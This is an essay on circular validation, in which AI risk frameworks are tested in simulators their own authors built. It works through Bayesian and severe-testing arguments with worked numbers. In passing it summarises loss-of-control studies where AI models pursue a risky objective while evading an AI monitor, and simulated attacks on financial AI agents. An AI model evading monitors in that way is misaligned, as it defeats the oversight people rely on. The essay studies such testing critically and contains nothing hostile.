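# Circular validation: testing AI risk models in simulations their authors built

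## What risk models, simulations and validation are

A risk framework, or risk model, is a set of claims about what makes a harm likely. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) write these frameworks to help regulators and companies decide which systems need the most attention. Many frameworks include a formula that turns ratings of a system into a single score. Authors often report that they have "validated" their framework by testing its claims against outcomes produced in a simulator, which is a synthetic environment. When the same people wrote both the framework and the simulator, readers have to decide how much weight to give the result.

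### An invented case

Suppose a team wants to rank AI agents, programs that take actions such as sending payments or editing files on a user's behalf, by risk. The team rates each agent from 0 to 1 on autonomy, access to valuable systems and weakness of human oversight, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk score. Because it has no record of real failures, it writes a simulator that generates several hundred agents with uniformly random ratings, gives each agent fifty tasks, and makes each task fail with probability 0.02 + 0.6 × score. The correlation between score and failure rate is about 0.91, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and the team reports that the simulation has validated its framework.

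This exercise could not have counted against the framework. The failure rule contains the score, so high scorers fail more often by construction. The correlation is 0.91 rather than 1 only because fifty tasks give a rough estimate of each agent's failure rate. With a thousand tasks per agent, it would rise above 0.99, but we would learn nothing more about AI agents. Such a finding is a built-in result, meaning that the code fixes it and no observation could have changed it. Built-in results are the extreme case of circular validation, in which a test's outcomes depend on the same assumptions as the claim being tested, so the claim would tend to pass even if it were false.

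Statisticians call whatever produces a set of data its data-generating process. The team's data came from one line of code and a random-number generator, while real failures come from a complex mix of AI systems, companies, users and attackers. Simulator relevance (r) is the probability that the simulator matches the world in the respects on which the tested claim depends. Here r is the probability that real failures rise with the product of those three ratings, which is very nearly the claim the team set out to test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It is about 1 for the simulated correlation, because the code would have returned that correlation either way. An outside outcome, which neither the framework nor the simulator produced, would be more useful. Examples include a real incident or observations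 that somebody withheld from the team.

### Verification, calibration and validation

The US Department of Defense's instruction on modelling and simulation (DoD, 2024) defines verification as determining that a simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. A colleague who reads the team's code and confirms that it multiplies the right numbers is doing verification. The invented simulator would pass this check. Verification is useful because code often contains mistakes. But the philosopher Eric Winsberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, warns that simulation results "are not automatically reliable" and that much of the expertise goes into deciding which of them to trust.

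Calibration means setting a model's free parameters so that its output fits given data. Say a client's logs show that 9.5 per cent of agents' tasks fail. The team's simulator already gives that average, but so does a version with a baseline of 0.095 and a multiplier of zero, in which failure does not depend on the score. The team might cite the match as a sign of realism, but it cannot use the logs to tell the two versions apart unless they also record which agents failed.

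Validation means checking whether a model is accurate enough about its real target for a stated purpose. DoD defines it in terms of the real world and a "specific intended use", and treats accreditation, the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for that use, as a separate step. Under this definition, the simulator itself needs validating, but the invented team used an unvalidated simulator to validate something else.

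### Why agreement with data confirms only in part

Real data would not have completely settled the matter either. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, if those words mean showing that it is true. At the time, US agencies were using such models to judge whether nuclear waste would stay in place under Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

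Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its result follows entirely from the meanings of its symbols. A groundwater model is open because it needs values for rock properties that nobody has measured everywhere. It also averages over blocks metres or kilometres wide, so it misses what happens in the pores, and even the measurements rest on inferences. When its forecast fails, the fault may lie in the main hypothesis or in any of these auxiliary assumptions.

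They say a successful forecast poses a worse dilemma. Different models can produce the same output, as the two versions of the invented simulator did, and errors in two assumptions can cancel so that a faulty model looks right. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, a writer promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds her at her desk cannot infer that it is raining, since she may be working in good weather.

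Oreskes and colleagues also doubted a common safeguard, in which modellers calibrate a model on half of the data and check it against the other half. In their experience, the model usually fails the check and the modellers tune it again, so they end up using the second half for calibration too. They cite a review of five studies that compared past groundwater forecasts with what happened and found that none of the models had predicted accurately. A model can still be confirmed to a degree, which increases with the number and variety of observations that agree with it. They thought the same limits probably applied to many biological, economic and "artificial intelligence models".

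No general claim about nature can ever be verified in the 1994 article's sense, so the argument alone cannot distinguish a good weather model from the invented simulator. The difference is that the invented team has no observations, so it has not even partially confirmed its model. The closest practice to the team's test in the article is comparing a computer's numerical solution with an exact mathematical one. That comparison catches coding errors, but according to the article, a match "entails nothing" about whether either solution corresponds to material reality.

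### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker shares the worry about overconfidence, and thinks evaluators should test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than try to confirm the model itself. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) points out that scientists usually know from the start that a model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. If people treat one good fit as support for the whole model, they will also trust other outputs that the fit has no bearing on.

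By her definition, a model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose across uses of that type. Whether it does depends jointly on the target, the user, the method and the circumstances. Her example is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center would run, in their usual way, to predict whether water at given places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. For the invented framework, a hypothesis of this kind might be that an inspector who can examine ten of two hundred agents will find most of those about to cause losses by picking the ten with the highest scores. The framework could pass that test even if its scores were useless as probabilities. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) applies the same standard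 to computational models of society.

Analysts at Yucca Mountain had used an earlier version of this idea, asking only that a model be adequate for showing compliance with federal rules. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this left open whether the rules were adequate. The objection still applies, because Parker makes the evaluator state the purpose but somebody must still choose a good one. Parker also takes up a worry from the philosopher Joel Katzav that evaluators may never find out whether a model is adequate for demanding purposes, such as predicting the climate decades ahead within a set margin of error. She suggests considering an easier purpose, such as showing that an outcome is a real possibility. People who write AI risk frameworks could do the same, but they would then have to give up the claim to have validated a score.

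### Why AI risk research turns to simulation

Evaluators can test a model's adequacy directly by using it as intended and checking whether it works. This is undesirable for a model of how radioactive material would spread from a breached reactor, because the test would require a breach. Parker suggests testing such a model indirectly, by checking how well it reproduces the spread of other substances in other places and giving the results less weight the more those cases differ from the reactor. If the test sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success at those sites is only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor.

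Research on severe AI risk is in a similar position, with fewer substitutes available. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. It notes that historical data are lacking and that validated mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk still need to be developed. For the worst outcomes, the difficulty is one of principle, because evidence from a real case might come too late to act on. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the possibility that AI systems might come to operate durably beyond human control, and it uses contained simulations because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control.

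Lesser harms do leave a record, but it is incomplete. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that databases of AI incidents cannot measure risk unless we also know how many systems are in use and what share of incidents is reported. Self-driving cars are an exception, because mandatory reporting makes it possible to calculate incident rates per distance travelled. Real-world outcomes for testing AI risk models are therefore scarce but not absent, and the case for simulation is strongest for harms where predictions are hardest to check against reality.

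### Who or what determines the outcome

"Simulation" covers at least three different set-ups in this literature, and they leave very different amounts of room for a framework to fail.

In some studies, as in the invented case, the authors' own equations produce the outcomes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, claim that an attack on an AI agent worsens several risk factors at once, so that multiplying their separate averages understates the expected loss. They simulate half a million episodes, with an attack in 3 per cent of them. In their code, an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.004 to 0.18, cuts the recoverable share of the damage from 0.85 to 0.25 and multiplies the reach of the harm by 2.5. Expected loss comes out 2.12 times as large as the product of the averages. Nagaraj and Lee describe their aim as "empirical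 falsification", but with those settings the simulation could not have contradicted them on the direction of the effect. The size of the effect follows from the assumptions and would be hard for a reader to guess, but it depends on parameters that they call illustrative. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) presents a scoring model of the same general type but describes it more modestly, as "parameterized rather than empirical", and states that its authors selected the parameters themselves.

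Other researchers put real AI systems into environments they wrote themselves. Huang and colleagues place 13 AI models in invented scenarios and count a failure only when a model completes the risky objective and also evades a monitor, which is itself an AI model. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to groups of agents. It fixes a deterministic environment and an indicator of risk in advance, then varies conditions such as which agents can communicate. In these tests, the AI systems' behavior decides the outcome, within limits the researchers set when they choose the situation, the available actions and the definition of failure. A model that the framework scores as high-risk may decline to misbehave, so the test can contradict the framework. It remains uncertain whether the written situation resembles the ones that matter.

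Language models can also stand in for people or institutions. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) have them play AI companies, funders and a regulator to see what happens when the makers of a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) keep its questions secret. The language models decide how to invest or when to intervene, while fixed rules compute test scores, market shares and the satisfaction of 51 groups of consumers. The outcome depends on both, so a reader has to ask whether a language model decides as a real regulator would and whether the rules attach the right consequences to its decisions. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a hypothesis generator and acknowledge that its structure partly defines the gap they measure between test scores and consumer satisfaction.

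*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) recommends keeping those two parts separate and stating the environment's rules explicitly so that others can audit them. The choice of language model, the personas, the prompts and the pattern of contacts also shape how such a society behaves, so *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating that behaviour as evidence about real causes unless the simulation has been calibrated against observations.

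### The charge of borrowed vocabulary

Some critics think AI safety research uses the terms of safety engineering without meeting its requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this argument, mainly about military AI, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In safety engineering, they write, verification ensures that a system meets its safety specifications, and validation confirms that it fulfils its purpose in its operational environment without unacceptable risk. Both require a defined application and an agreed threshold of risk. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no test exists for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers instead offer general benchmarks and hypothetical scenarios, and that describing these in engineering terms gives them "a veneer of safety".

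Their article is polemical. It treats catastrophic AI risk as speculation that serves the industry, which many researchers in the field would dispute, but its point about vocabulary does not depend on that view. Loose definitions of validation are not unique to AI either, since Oreskes and colleagues found them at government agencies three decades earlier. In fairness to AI researchers, they cannot run the tests that engineers run, because those tests would cause real harm.

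Weapons testers face the same constraint. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) permits simulation where scale or safety rules out a live test, but it requires testers to check the simulation against live data, starting with single components and working up to the whole system. They may not accredit the simulation until they have validated it for its intended use and range of conditions. An AI risk framework also has components that can be checked against real data. The invented team could not safely stage a disaster, but it could use the logs of agents already at work to check whether weak oversight goes with more failures.

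## How far a passed test should raise belief

How much a pass should change a reader's mind depends on how probable the pass would have been if the framework were wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

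In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the first hypothesis relative to the second, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

### One framework and three tests

A reader might assign a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a framework ranks real AI systems correctly, meaning that systems with higher scores fail more often. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The framework's authors then report that it passed a test.

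If the simulator computes failures from the framework's own formula, as the invented team's did, the framework has about a 0.98 probability of passing whether or not it is right about the world. The remaining 0.02 allows for an unlucky run of random numbers. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.98 = 1, so the reader's probability for the claim should stay at 0.3.

Now suppose that colleagues who had never seen the formula wrote the failure rules, using engineers' accounts of past faults. The colleagues share some of the authors' assumptions, so the simulator is only partly independent. A correct framework would pass with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. The ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 0.86 and belief to about 0.46.

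Passing a test against outside outcomes should raise belief more than passing one in the authors' own simulation. If the authors test the framework on a year of incident records they have not seen, a correct framework might again pass with probability 0.8, and a wrong one with probability only 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so the odds that the framework is correct rise to 3.4, and belief rises to about 0.77.

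A correct framework is more likely to pass the circular test than the others, but passing it provides no evidence that the framework is correct. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often a wrong framework would pass. A pass can multiply the odds that a framework is correct by at most 1 divided by that rate, because no pass rate can exceed 1. The probabilities here are invented, and in practice readers have to estimate them, although researchers can sometimes measure how often a wrong method passes by running it on invented data with a known answer.

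In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo reproduces a common set of labels adapted from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Ratios between 1 and 3 are labeled "anecdotal" evidence, those between 3 and 10 moderate, and those between 10 and 30 strong. By that standard, even the test on incident records gives only moderate evidence.

### Adding the chance that the simulator is irrelevant

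The figures for the partly independent simulator leave out r, the chance that the simulator is relevant to the real world. In a relevant simulator, the framework passes with probability a if the claim is true and b if it is false. In an irrelevant one, the framework passes with probability c either way.

A pass can come about in two ways. If the claim is true, there is a probability r that the simulator is relevant and the framework passes at rate a, and a probability 1 − r that it is irrelevant and the framework passes at rate c. The same reasoning with b in place of a covers the case where the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore:

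[ra + (1 − r)c] / [rb + (1 − r)c]

Suppose a relevant simulator would be as discriminating as the incident records, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, and an irrelevant one would pass the framework nine times in ten. If r is 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.26, or about 3.2, and belief rises from 0.3 to 0.57. If r is 0.2, the ratio is 0.88/0.74, or about 1.2, and belief rises from 0.3 to 0.34. The test is equally good in both cases, but a reader who doubts the simulator's relevance learns less from a pass because an irrelevant simulator would probably have produced one anyway.

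Philosophers have studied the same problem for laboratory instruments. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, consider a hypothesis, an observable consequence of it, and an instrument that reports whether the consequence holds. With some probability the instrument is reliable and its report is true. Otherwise it is a "randomizer", which gives a positive report at a fixed rate regardless of the facts. Their formula for a positive report has exactly the form above, with the instrument in place of the simulator. In their numerical example, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/2, and so does the instrument's reliability. The consequence has probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report half the time. One positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.5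 to 0.625, whereas a fully reliable instrument would have raised it to 0.75.

### Why more runs cannot make up for low relevance

Simulated runs are easy to repeat, so a team can report dozens of passes. Suppose it runs n separate tests in the same simulator, each with newly generated agents, and the framework passes them all. Let a = 1, which favors the team, so that a correct framework always passes in a relevant simulator. Let c = 1 as well, so that an irrelevant simulator passes everything, which fairly describes one that authors have unknowingly built to agree with them. A wrong framework sometimes fails in a relevant simulator, so b is below 1.

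If the claim is true, the probability of n passes is r + (1 − r) = 1. If the claim is false, it is rbⁿ + (1 − r), because a wrong framework has to survive all n tests in a relevant simulator but survives automatically in an irrelevant one. The likelihood ratio is:

1 / [rbⁿ + (1 − r)]

As n grows, bⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/(1 − r). When r is 0.2, this ceiling is 1.25, so passes can raise the reader's belief from 0.3 to at most 0.35, however many there are. When r is 0.8, the ceiling is 5 and belief can reach 0.68. To get from 0.3 to 0.9 on simulated passes alone, the reader would need a ratio of 21, which requires being more than 95 per cent sure beforehand that the simulator was relevant.

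Most of the gain comes early. With r = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the ratio is 1.9 after one pass, 3.0 after two and 4.8 after five. An analyst who assumed the simulator was certainly relevant would give each pass a ratio of 1/0.4 = 2.5, multiply the five together to get 98, and reach a belief of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.67. Multiplying is correct only for independent evidence, as Steele and Werndl explain, and these five passes all depend on the same simulator. In the long run, the passes also lower the reader's belief that the simulator is relevant, from 0.8 to about 0.55, because the reader began by thinking the framework was probably wrong, and a relevant simulator should at some point have exposed a wrong framework.

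The problem is worse if a relevant simulator would sometimes fail even a correct framework, as most realistic tests would. If r stays at 0.8 and c at 1, but a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, belief rises from 0.3 to 0.56 after one pass and 0.59 after two, then falls to 0.38 after ten and 0.31 after twenty. It falls because a correct framework would have only about a 1 per cent chance of passing twenty times in a row in a relevant simulator, so an unbroken record suggests that the simulator passes everything.

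Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that even a small chance of a hidden fault can limit how far agreeing evidence should raise belief. In one example, witnesses to a crime pick a suspect out of a police line-up, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the police biased the line-up towards that suspect. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 per cent certain, and beyond a certain point each extra witness lowers the probability. They note that under ancient Jewish law a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn. A reader might reasonably put the chance of a fault in a simulator of AI accidents well above 1 per cent.

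### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a simulator is either relevant or irrelevant, whereas a real one may get some features of the world right and others wrong. It also assumes that a pass in an irrelevant simulator carries no information. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) drops that second assumption for instruments. The derivation for repeated passes also assumes that the runs are independent of one another, given whether the simulator is relevant and whether the claim is true. If the generated agents closely resemble each other, the ratio will rise more slowly.

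How far a passed test should raise belief also depends on how an irrelevant simulator errs. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that faulty sources of evidence in science are seldom like the randomizers that Bovens and Hartmann describe. His example is OPERA, the physics experiment that appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Other physicists suspected a systematic fault in the set-up, so Claveau argues that they would have been indifferent to an identical second run with the same result. If an unreliable source always errs in the same direction, a second positive report from it adds nothing to the first. When that direction is certain to be positive, his model gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − r) for one report or for many, which is the ceiling derived above. An author's own simulator is more like this kind of source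 than like a randomizer, because its assumptions stay the same from run to run.

The assumption most at risk in a circular validation is that r does not depend on the claim. The formula has the same r above and below the line. But if the authors wrote the simulator from the same ideas as the framework, then a world in which those ideas are wrong is also a world in which the simulator is irrelevant. Write r₁ for the simulator's relevance supposing the claim is true, and r₀ for its relevance supposing the claim is false. The ratio becomes:

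[r₁a + (1 − r₁)c] / [r₀b + (1 − r₀)c]

With a = c = 1, the ceiling is now 1/(1 − r₀). The invented team's simulator can match the world only if real failures rise with the score, so r₀ is practically zero and the ceiling is about 1. The team may sincerely think its simulator is realistic, but that confidence bears only on r₁, which is no longer in the formula. A pass should raise a reader's belief only if the reader has reason to think the simulator would still resemble the world if the framework were wrong.

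Bovens and Hartmann relax the same assumption by letting the instrument's reliability depend on an auxiliary theory that is more probable if the hypothesis is true. They worry about a hypothesis and an auxiliary theory that come from "the same deceitful family", but find that the connection can strengthen the evidence as well as weaken it. In one illustration, the auxiliary theory has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, and unreliable instruments give positive reports half the time. A positive report is then 2.25 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. With an equally reliable instrument and no such connection, this ratio would be 1.7 for a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 and 5.25 for one with a prior of 0.8, so the connection weakens the evidence when people already find the hypothesis plausible.

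The benefit for improbable hypotheses disappears if an irrelevant simulator passes everything. With a = c = 1, the ratio depends only on r₀, which is lower than the overall r whenever relevance and the claim are positively correlated. That correlation therefore always weakens the evidence.

### Adding a second simulator

A second simulator can raise the ceiling if its faults are unrelated to those of the first. If each has r = 0.8, their ceilings of 5 multiply to 25, and passing both tests can raise belief from 0.3 to as much as 0.91. If the same team builds both on the same doubtful assumption, either both are relevant or neither is, and the ceiling stays at 5.

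Physicists face this problem with black holes. Nobody has observed the faint radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted they emit, so experimenters look for a similar effect in fluids and ultracold gases, where sound waves can be trapped much as light is near a black hole. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, prove that such an experiment can raise the probability of the real effect if some background assumption supports the models of both systems. They also find that the benefit levels off as experimenters add new kinds of fluid or gas. Under plausible starting probabilities, even a very large and varied set of these experiments would not conclusively confirm the radiation. They also show that experimenters learn less about black holes from a stand-in whose physics they already understand well. This matters for simulators too, because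 authors know their own code better than anyone.

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that the connection between the laboratory and the black hole is an assumption of the model, and that the experiments do not establish it. Dardashti and colleagues concede part of this, saying that their analysis does not by itself validate the argument for confirmation. The same objection applies to r. Bayes' rule shows what follows from a given value of r, but something other than the passed tests has to justify that value.

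More variety among sources is not always better. Claveau also considers partly independent sources and finds that greater independence can sometimes reduce the support from two positive reports. In his model, this happens only when trust in each source is below about 0.18, which could include an author's own simulators if readers have good reason to distrust them.

### Severity

Mayo judges evidence by how severely a claim has been tested, without assigning the claim a probability. She requires that the data agree with the claim, and that the claim has passed a test it would probably not have passed so well if it were false. Her book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) gives a minimal version of this requirement that she expects everyone to accept. If a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim, and had little or no ability to find flaws in it, the result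 is "bad evidence, no test".

The two accounts give the same ranking of the framework's three tests. A wrong framework would have failed the circular test with probability 0.02, the partly independent simulator with probability 0.6 and the incident records with probability 0.9. The circular pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and almost no severity. It also fails the first part of the severity requirement in one version that Mayo cites, under which data agree with a claim only if they are more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Low relevance also reduces severity. With r = 0.2 in the earlier example, a wrong framework would still have passed with probability 0.74.

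Bayesians and Mayo differ about what a good result lets anyone conclude. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who gave the framework a probability of 0.9 before seeing a circular validation would still give it 0.9 afterwards. Mayo would say that the claim remains untested, however plausible it is. Her example is the Higgs particle, which physicists thought probable long before experiments around 2012 tested its existence well. The distinction between probable and well tested is useful when authors defend a circular validation by pointing out that their framework is sensible, since the framework may well be sensible even though the simulation did not show it.

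Some statisticians use the likelihood ratio between two particular hypotheses, called a Bayes factor, as a test. Mayo objects that one hypothesis can do far better than its rival and still be poorly tested. For example, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it overwhelmingly favours the rival hypothesis that 90 per cent of swans are white, but it does almost nothing to rule out other percentages.

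Someone testing a risk framework can make the same mistake by comparing its score only with random ranking. If a correct framework would pass the test 80 per cent of the time and a randomly ordered list 10 per cent, the ratio is 8. But failures might depend only on how much access an agent has to valuable systems, and not on autonomy or oversight. A score combining all three would still correlate with failures and might pass 70 per cent of the time. If the reader considers these two ways of being wrong equally likely, a wrong framework would pass 40 per cent of the time and the ratio is 2. Bayesians can avoid the error by including every serious alternative, and Mayo says that her complaint is about Bayes factor tests, not Bayesian inference in general. She would add that the average hides the fact that the claim has passed a fairly severe test against random ranking but a poor one against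 the hypothesis that only access matters.

The most basic dispute is over whether the researchers' procedure affects the strength of evidence once the data are in. Many Bayesians hold that only the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis counts. Mayo replies that a researcher who keeps collecting data until a result looks significant is certain to get one eventually, even when there is no effect. She also argues that readers can't fix this by giving the claim a low prior, because the procedure has damaged the test's ability to find errors. The issue matters in practice for simulations because researchers can easily run them again to collect more data.

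### Revising the simulator until the framework passes

A pass can raise belief only if a failure would have lowered it. In the partly independent simulator, a correct framework fails with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. A reader who starts with a belief of 0.3 that the framework is correct should expect a pass with probability 0.52, which would raise that belief to 0.46, and a failure with probability 0.48, which would lower it to 0.125. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.3, the same as the starting belief. If the authors would have treated any failure as a bug and changed the simulator until the framework passed, they would report success whether or not the framework is right, so their report should not change the reader's belief.

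Authors who respond to a failed test by looking for a bug in the simulator need not be dishonest. Suppose the simulator has an even chance of being relevant. If it is relevant, it passes a correct framework with probability a = 0.8 and an incorrect one with probability b = 0.1. If it is irrelevant, it passes either one half the time. After a failure, an outsider who gave the framework a probability of 0.3 should lower it to 0.18 and raise their trust in the simulator from 0.5 to 0.58. Authors who started at 0.9 should lower their belief only to 0.82, and their trust in the simulator should fall from 0.5 to 0.35. The outsider therefore mainly blames the framework while the authors mainly blame the simulator, although both apply the same rule to the same failure.

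When a framework fails a test in a simulation its authors built, the simulation often does contain an error, and they are right to fix it. But authors look harder for errors after a failure than after a pass, so an error that makes the framework look good is more likely to go unnoticed. Any change they would not have made after a pass gives the framework another chance to succeed.

In a simple case, it is easy to calculate how much repeated attempts weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose the authors will make up to k independent attempts and report only the first pass. The probability that they report a pass is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ if the framework is correct and 1 − (1 − b)ᵏ if it is wrong, where a and b are the pass rates for a single attempt. The table gives the resulting likelihood ratio and the updated belief of a reader who started at 0.3 and knew k.

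| Attempts allowed | Partly independent simulator (0.8 against 0.4): ratio | Belief | Outside outcomes (0.8 against 0.1): ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 8.0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 5.1 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 3.7 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.40 |

After five attempts, a simulated pass provides almost no evidence for the risk model, but a reader who does not know about the revisions will use the table's top row. Tests against outside outcomes lose less of their value. They still lose some, because authors who cannot change the incidents can adjust the formula or redefine which incidents count. The table probably understates the problem, because a revision aimed at the cause of a failure is more likely to produce a pass than a fresh random draw would be.

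This calculation also reduces the disagreement between Mayo and the Bayesians. A reader usually learns only that the authors reported a pass, not the results of every run, and the probability of that report depends on what they would have done after a failure. Mayo (2008) similarly argues that the severity of a test depends on the rule researchers used to construct the result. The two sides still disagree when authors disclose every run, because many Bayesians would then draw conclusions from the data without asking how the authors decided when to stop, which Mayo would still want to know.

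Her book describes a case in which such decisions affected patients. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 people signed up for clinical trials at Duke University that were supposed to match cancer treatments to individual tumours. The trials relied on a prediction model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins. Researchers usually test such a model on samples they didn't use to build it, but a student had raised the concern that the developers kept only the samples that fitted best and removed over half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, researchers at another cancer centre, kept the samples for building the model separate from those for testing it, the model predicted no better than chance. According to Mayo, Potti dismissed their result, saying they had not used his method.

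## Which kinds of circular reasoning spoil evidence

Scientists often rely on one part of a theory while testing another, or use the same data to build a model and to judge it. Both practices are circular in a loose sense, but they can still produce good evidence. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have tried to say which kinds of circularity do harm, and much of their debate is about an example involving a driver and her fuel gauge.

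### The driver and the fuel gauge

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, who has no evidence about whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right. She does the same with many other readings on other days, without ever looking in the tank, and concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

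Vogel aimed the story at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is in fact reliable, so a reliabilist seems bound to say that her beliefs about the tank are justified, and the rest follows. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. On the first day, Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full.
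2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct that day.
3. If so, she is justified, after ten such days, in believing that the gauge has made no errors.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.
5. Therefore, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, but every step is hard to give up. Someone who rejects step 2 has to say that Roxanne is entitled to believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the two match. Step 3 is open to some doubt because small chances of error add up over many days. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, replies that the run can be short enough to keep the total small and still long enough to generalise from. Anyone who stops at step 4 must treat a perfect record as a coincidence.

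The remaining candidate is step 1, where Roxanne trusts the gauge about the tank with no prior reason to think it reliable. Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that this is her mistake. He compares her with Raymond, who wants to know whether a stranger is trustworthy, asks him, and believes the answer. On this view, both go wrong by trusting a source they should not yet trust about anything, and neither commits a special error of circularity.

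Rejecting step 1 may rule out too much. If we need a prior reason to trust our eyes, and can get one only by using our eyes, we can never be justified in trusting them. Many philosophers therefore allow some sources to justify beliefs without prior evidence that they are reliable, and then face what Cohen named the problem of easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) describes Cohen's example of a father and son shopping for a red table. The son worries that a table that looks red may be white with red lights shining on it. The father answers that it looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. His reply is too easy, because a white table under red lights would also look red.

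Philosophers disagree about how much circularity to tolerate. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, reached mixed but mostly optimistic conclusions about justifying trust in a source of belief, and James Van Cleve has argued that any theory immune to bootstrapping leads to scepticism. That result would be hard to accept for eyesight, but users of a simulator can avoid it because they have other sources of evidence to check the simulator against. Crispin Wright thinks we are entitled to trust perception without evidence, but according to Titelbaum, he would still require evidence that a fuel gauge works.

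### Investigations that cannot lose

Titelbaum suggests that bootstrapping is objectionable because it would allow a "no-lose investigation". An investigation of a claim is of this kind if three conditions hold beforehand:

- The investigator is not yet justified in believing the claim.
- The investigator knows that the investigation will not justify believing that the claim is false.
- The investigator knows that, if the claim is true, the investigation will end up justifying it.

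He illustrates this with a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The king orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests. If the rumour is true, the stories must be true, and if it is false, Giacomo must invent convincing ones. Every story Giacomo tells happens to be true, but the king has still learned nothing about the rumour, because he ordered the favourable evidence himself.

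Whether passing a test is good evidence depends on what the investigator knows in advance, not on whether the test was bound to succeed. A man who drills directly above a large oil deposit is certain to find oil, but he doesn't know that, so striking it is good evidence. Likewise, a correct risk framework may be almost certain to pass a test against real incidents, but the pass still counts because nobody could have been sure of it beforehand.

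The invented team is in the king's position. Its simulator computed failures from the team's own risk score, so the team could tell from the code that the framework would pass. If passing could justify the framework whenever the framework happened to be right, the team would have a no-lose investigation.

The team's reasoning also follows the same steps as Roxanne's. The simulator makes an agent with a score of 0.5 fail about 32 per cent of its tasks. The team takes this as a fact about agents of that kind, notes that the score agrees with it, repeats the comparison for several hundred agents and concludes that the score is reliable. Roxanne is better placed in one respect, because her gauge is connected to a tank, while the team has compared its score only with failures that the simulator generated from that score. The team could use incident records as an independent check, as Roxanne could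 use a dipstick.

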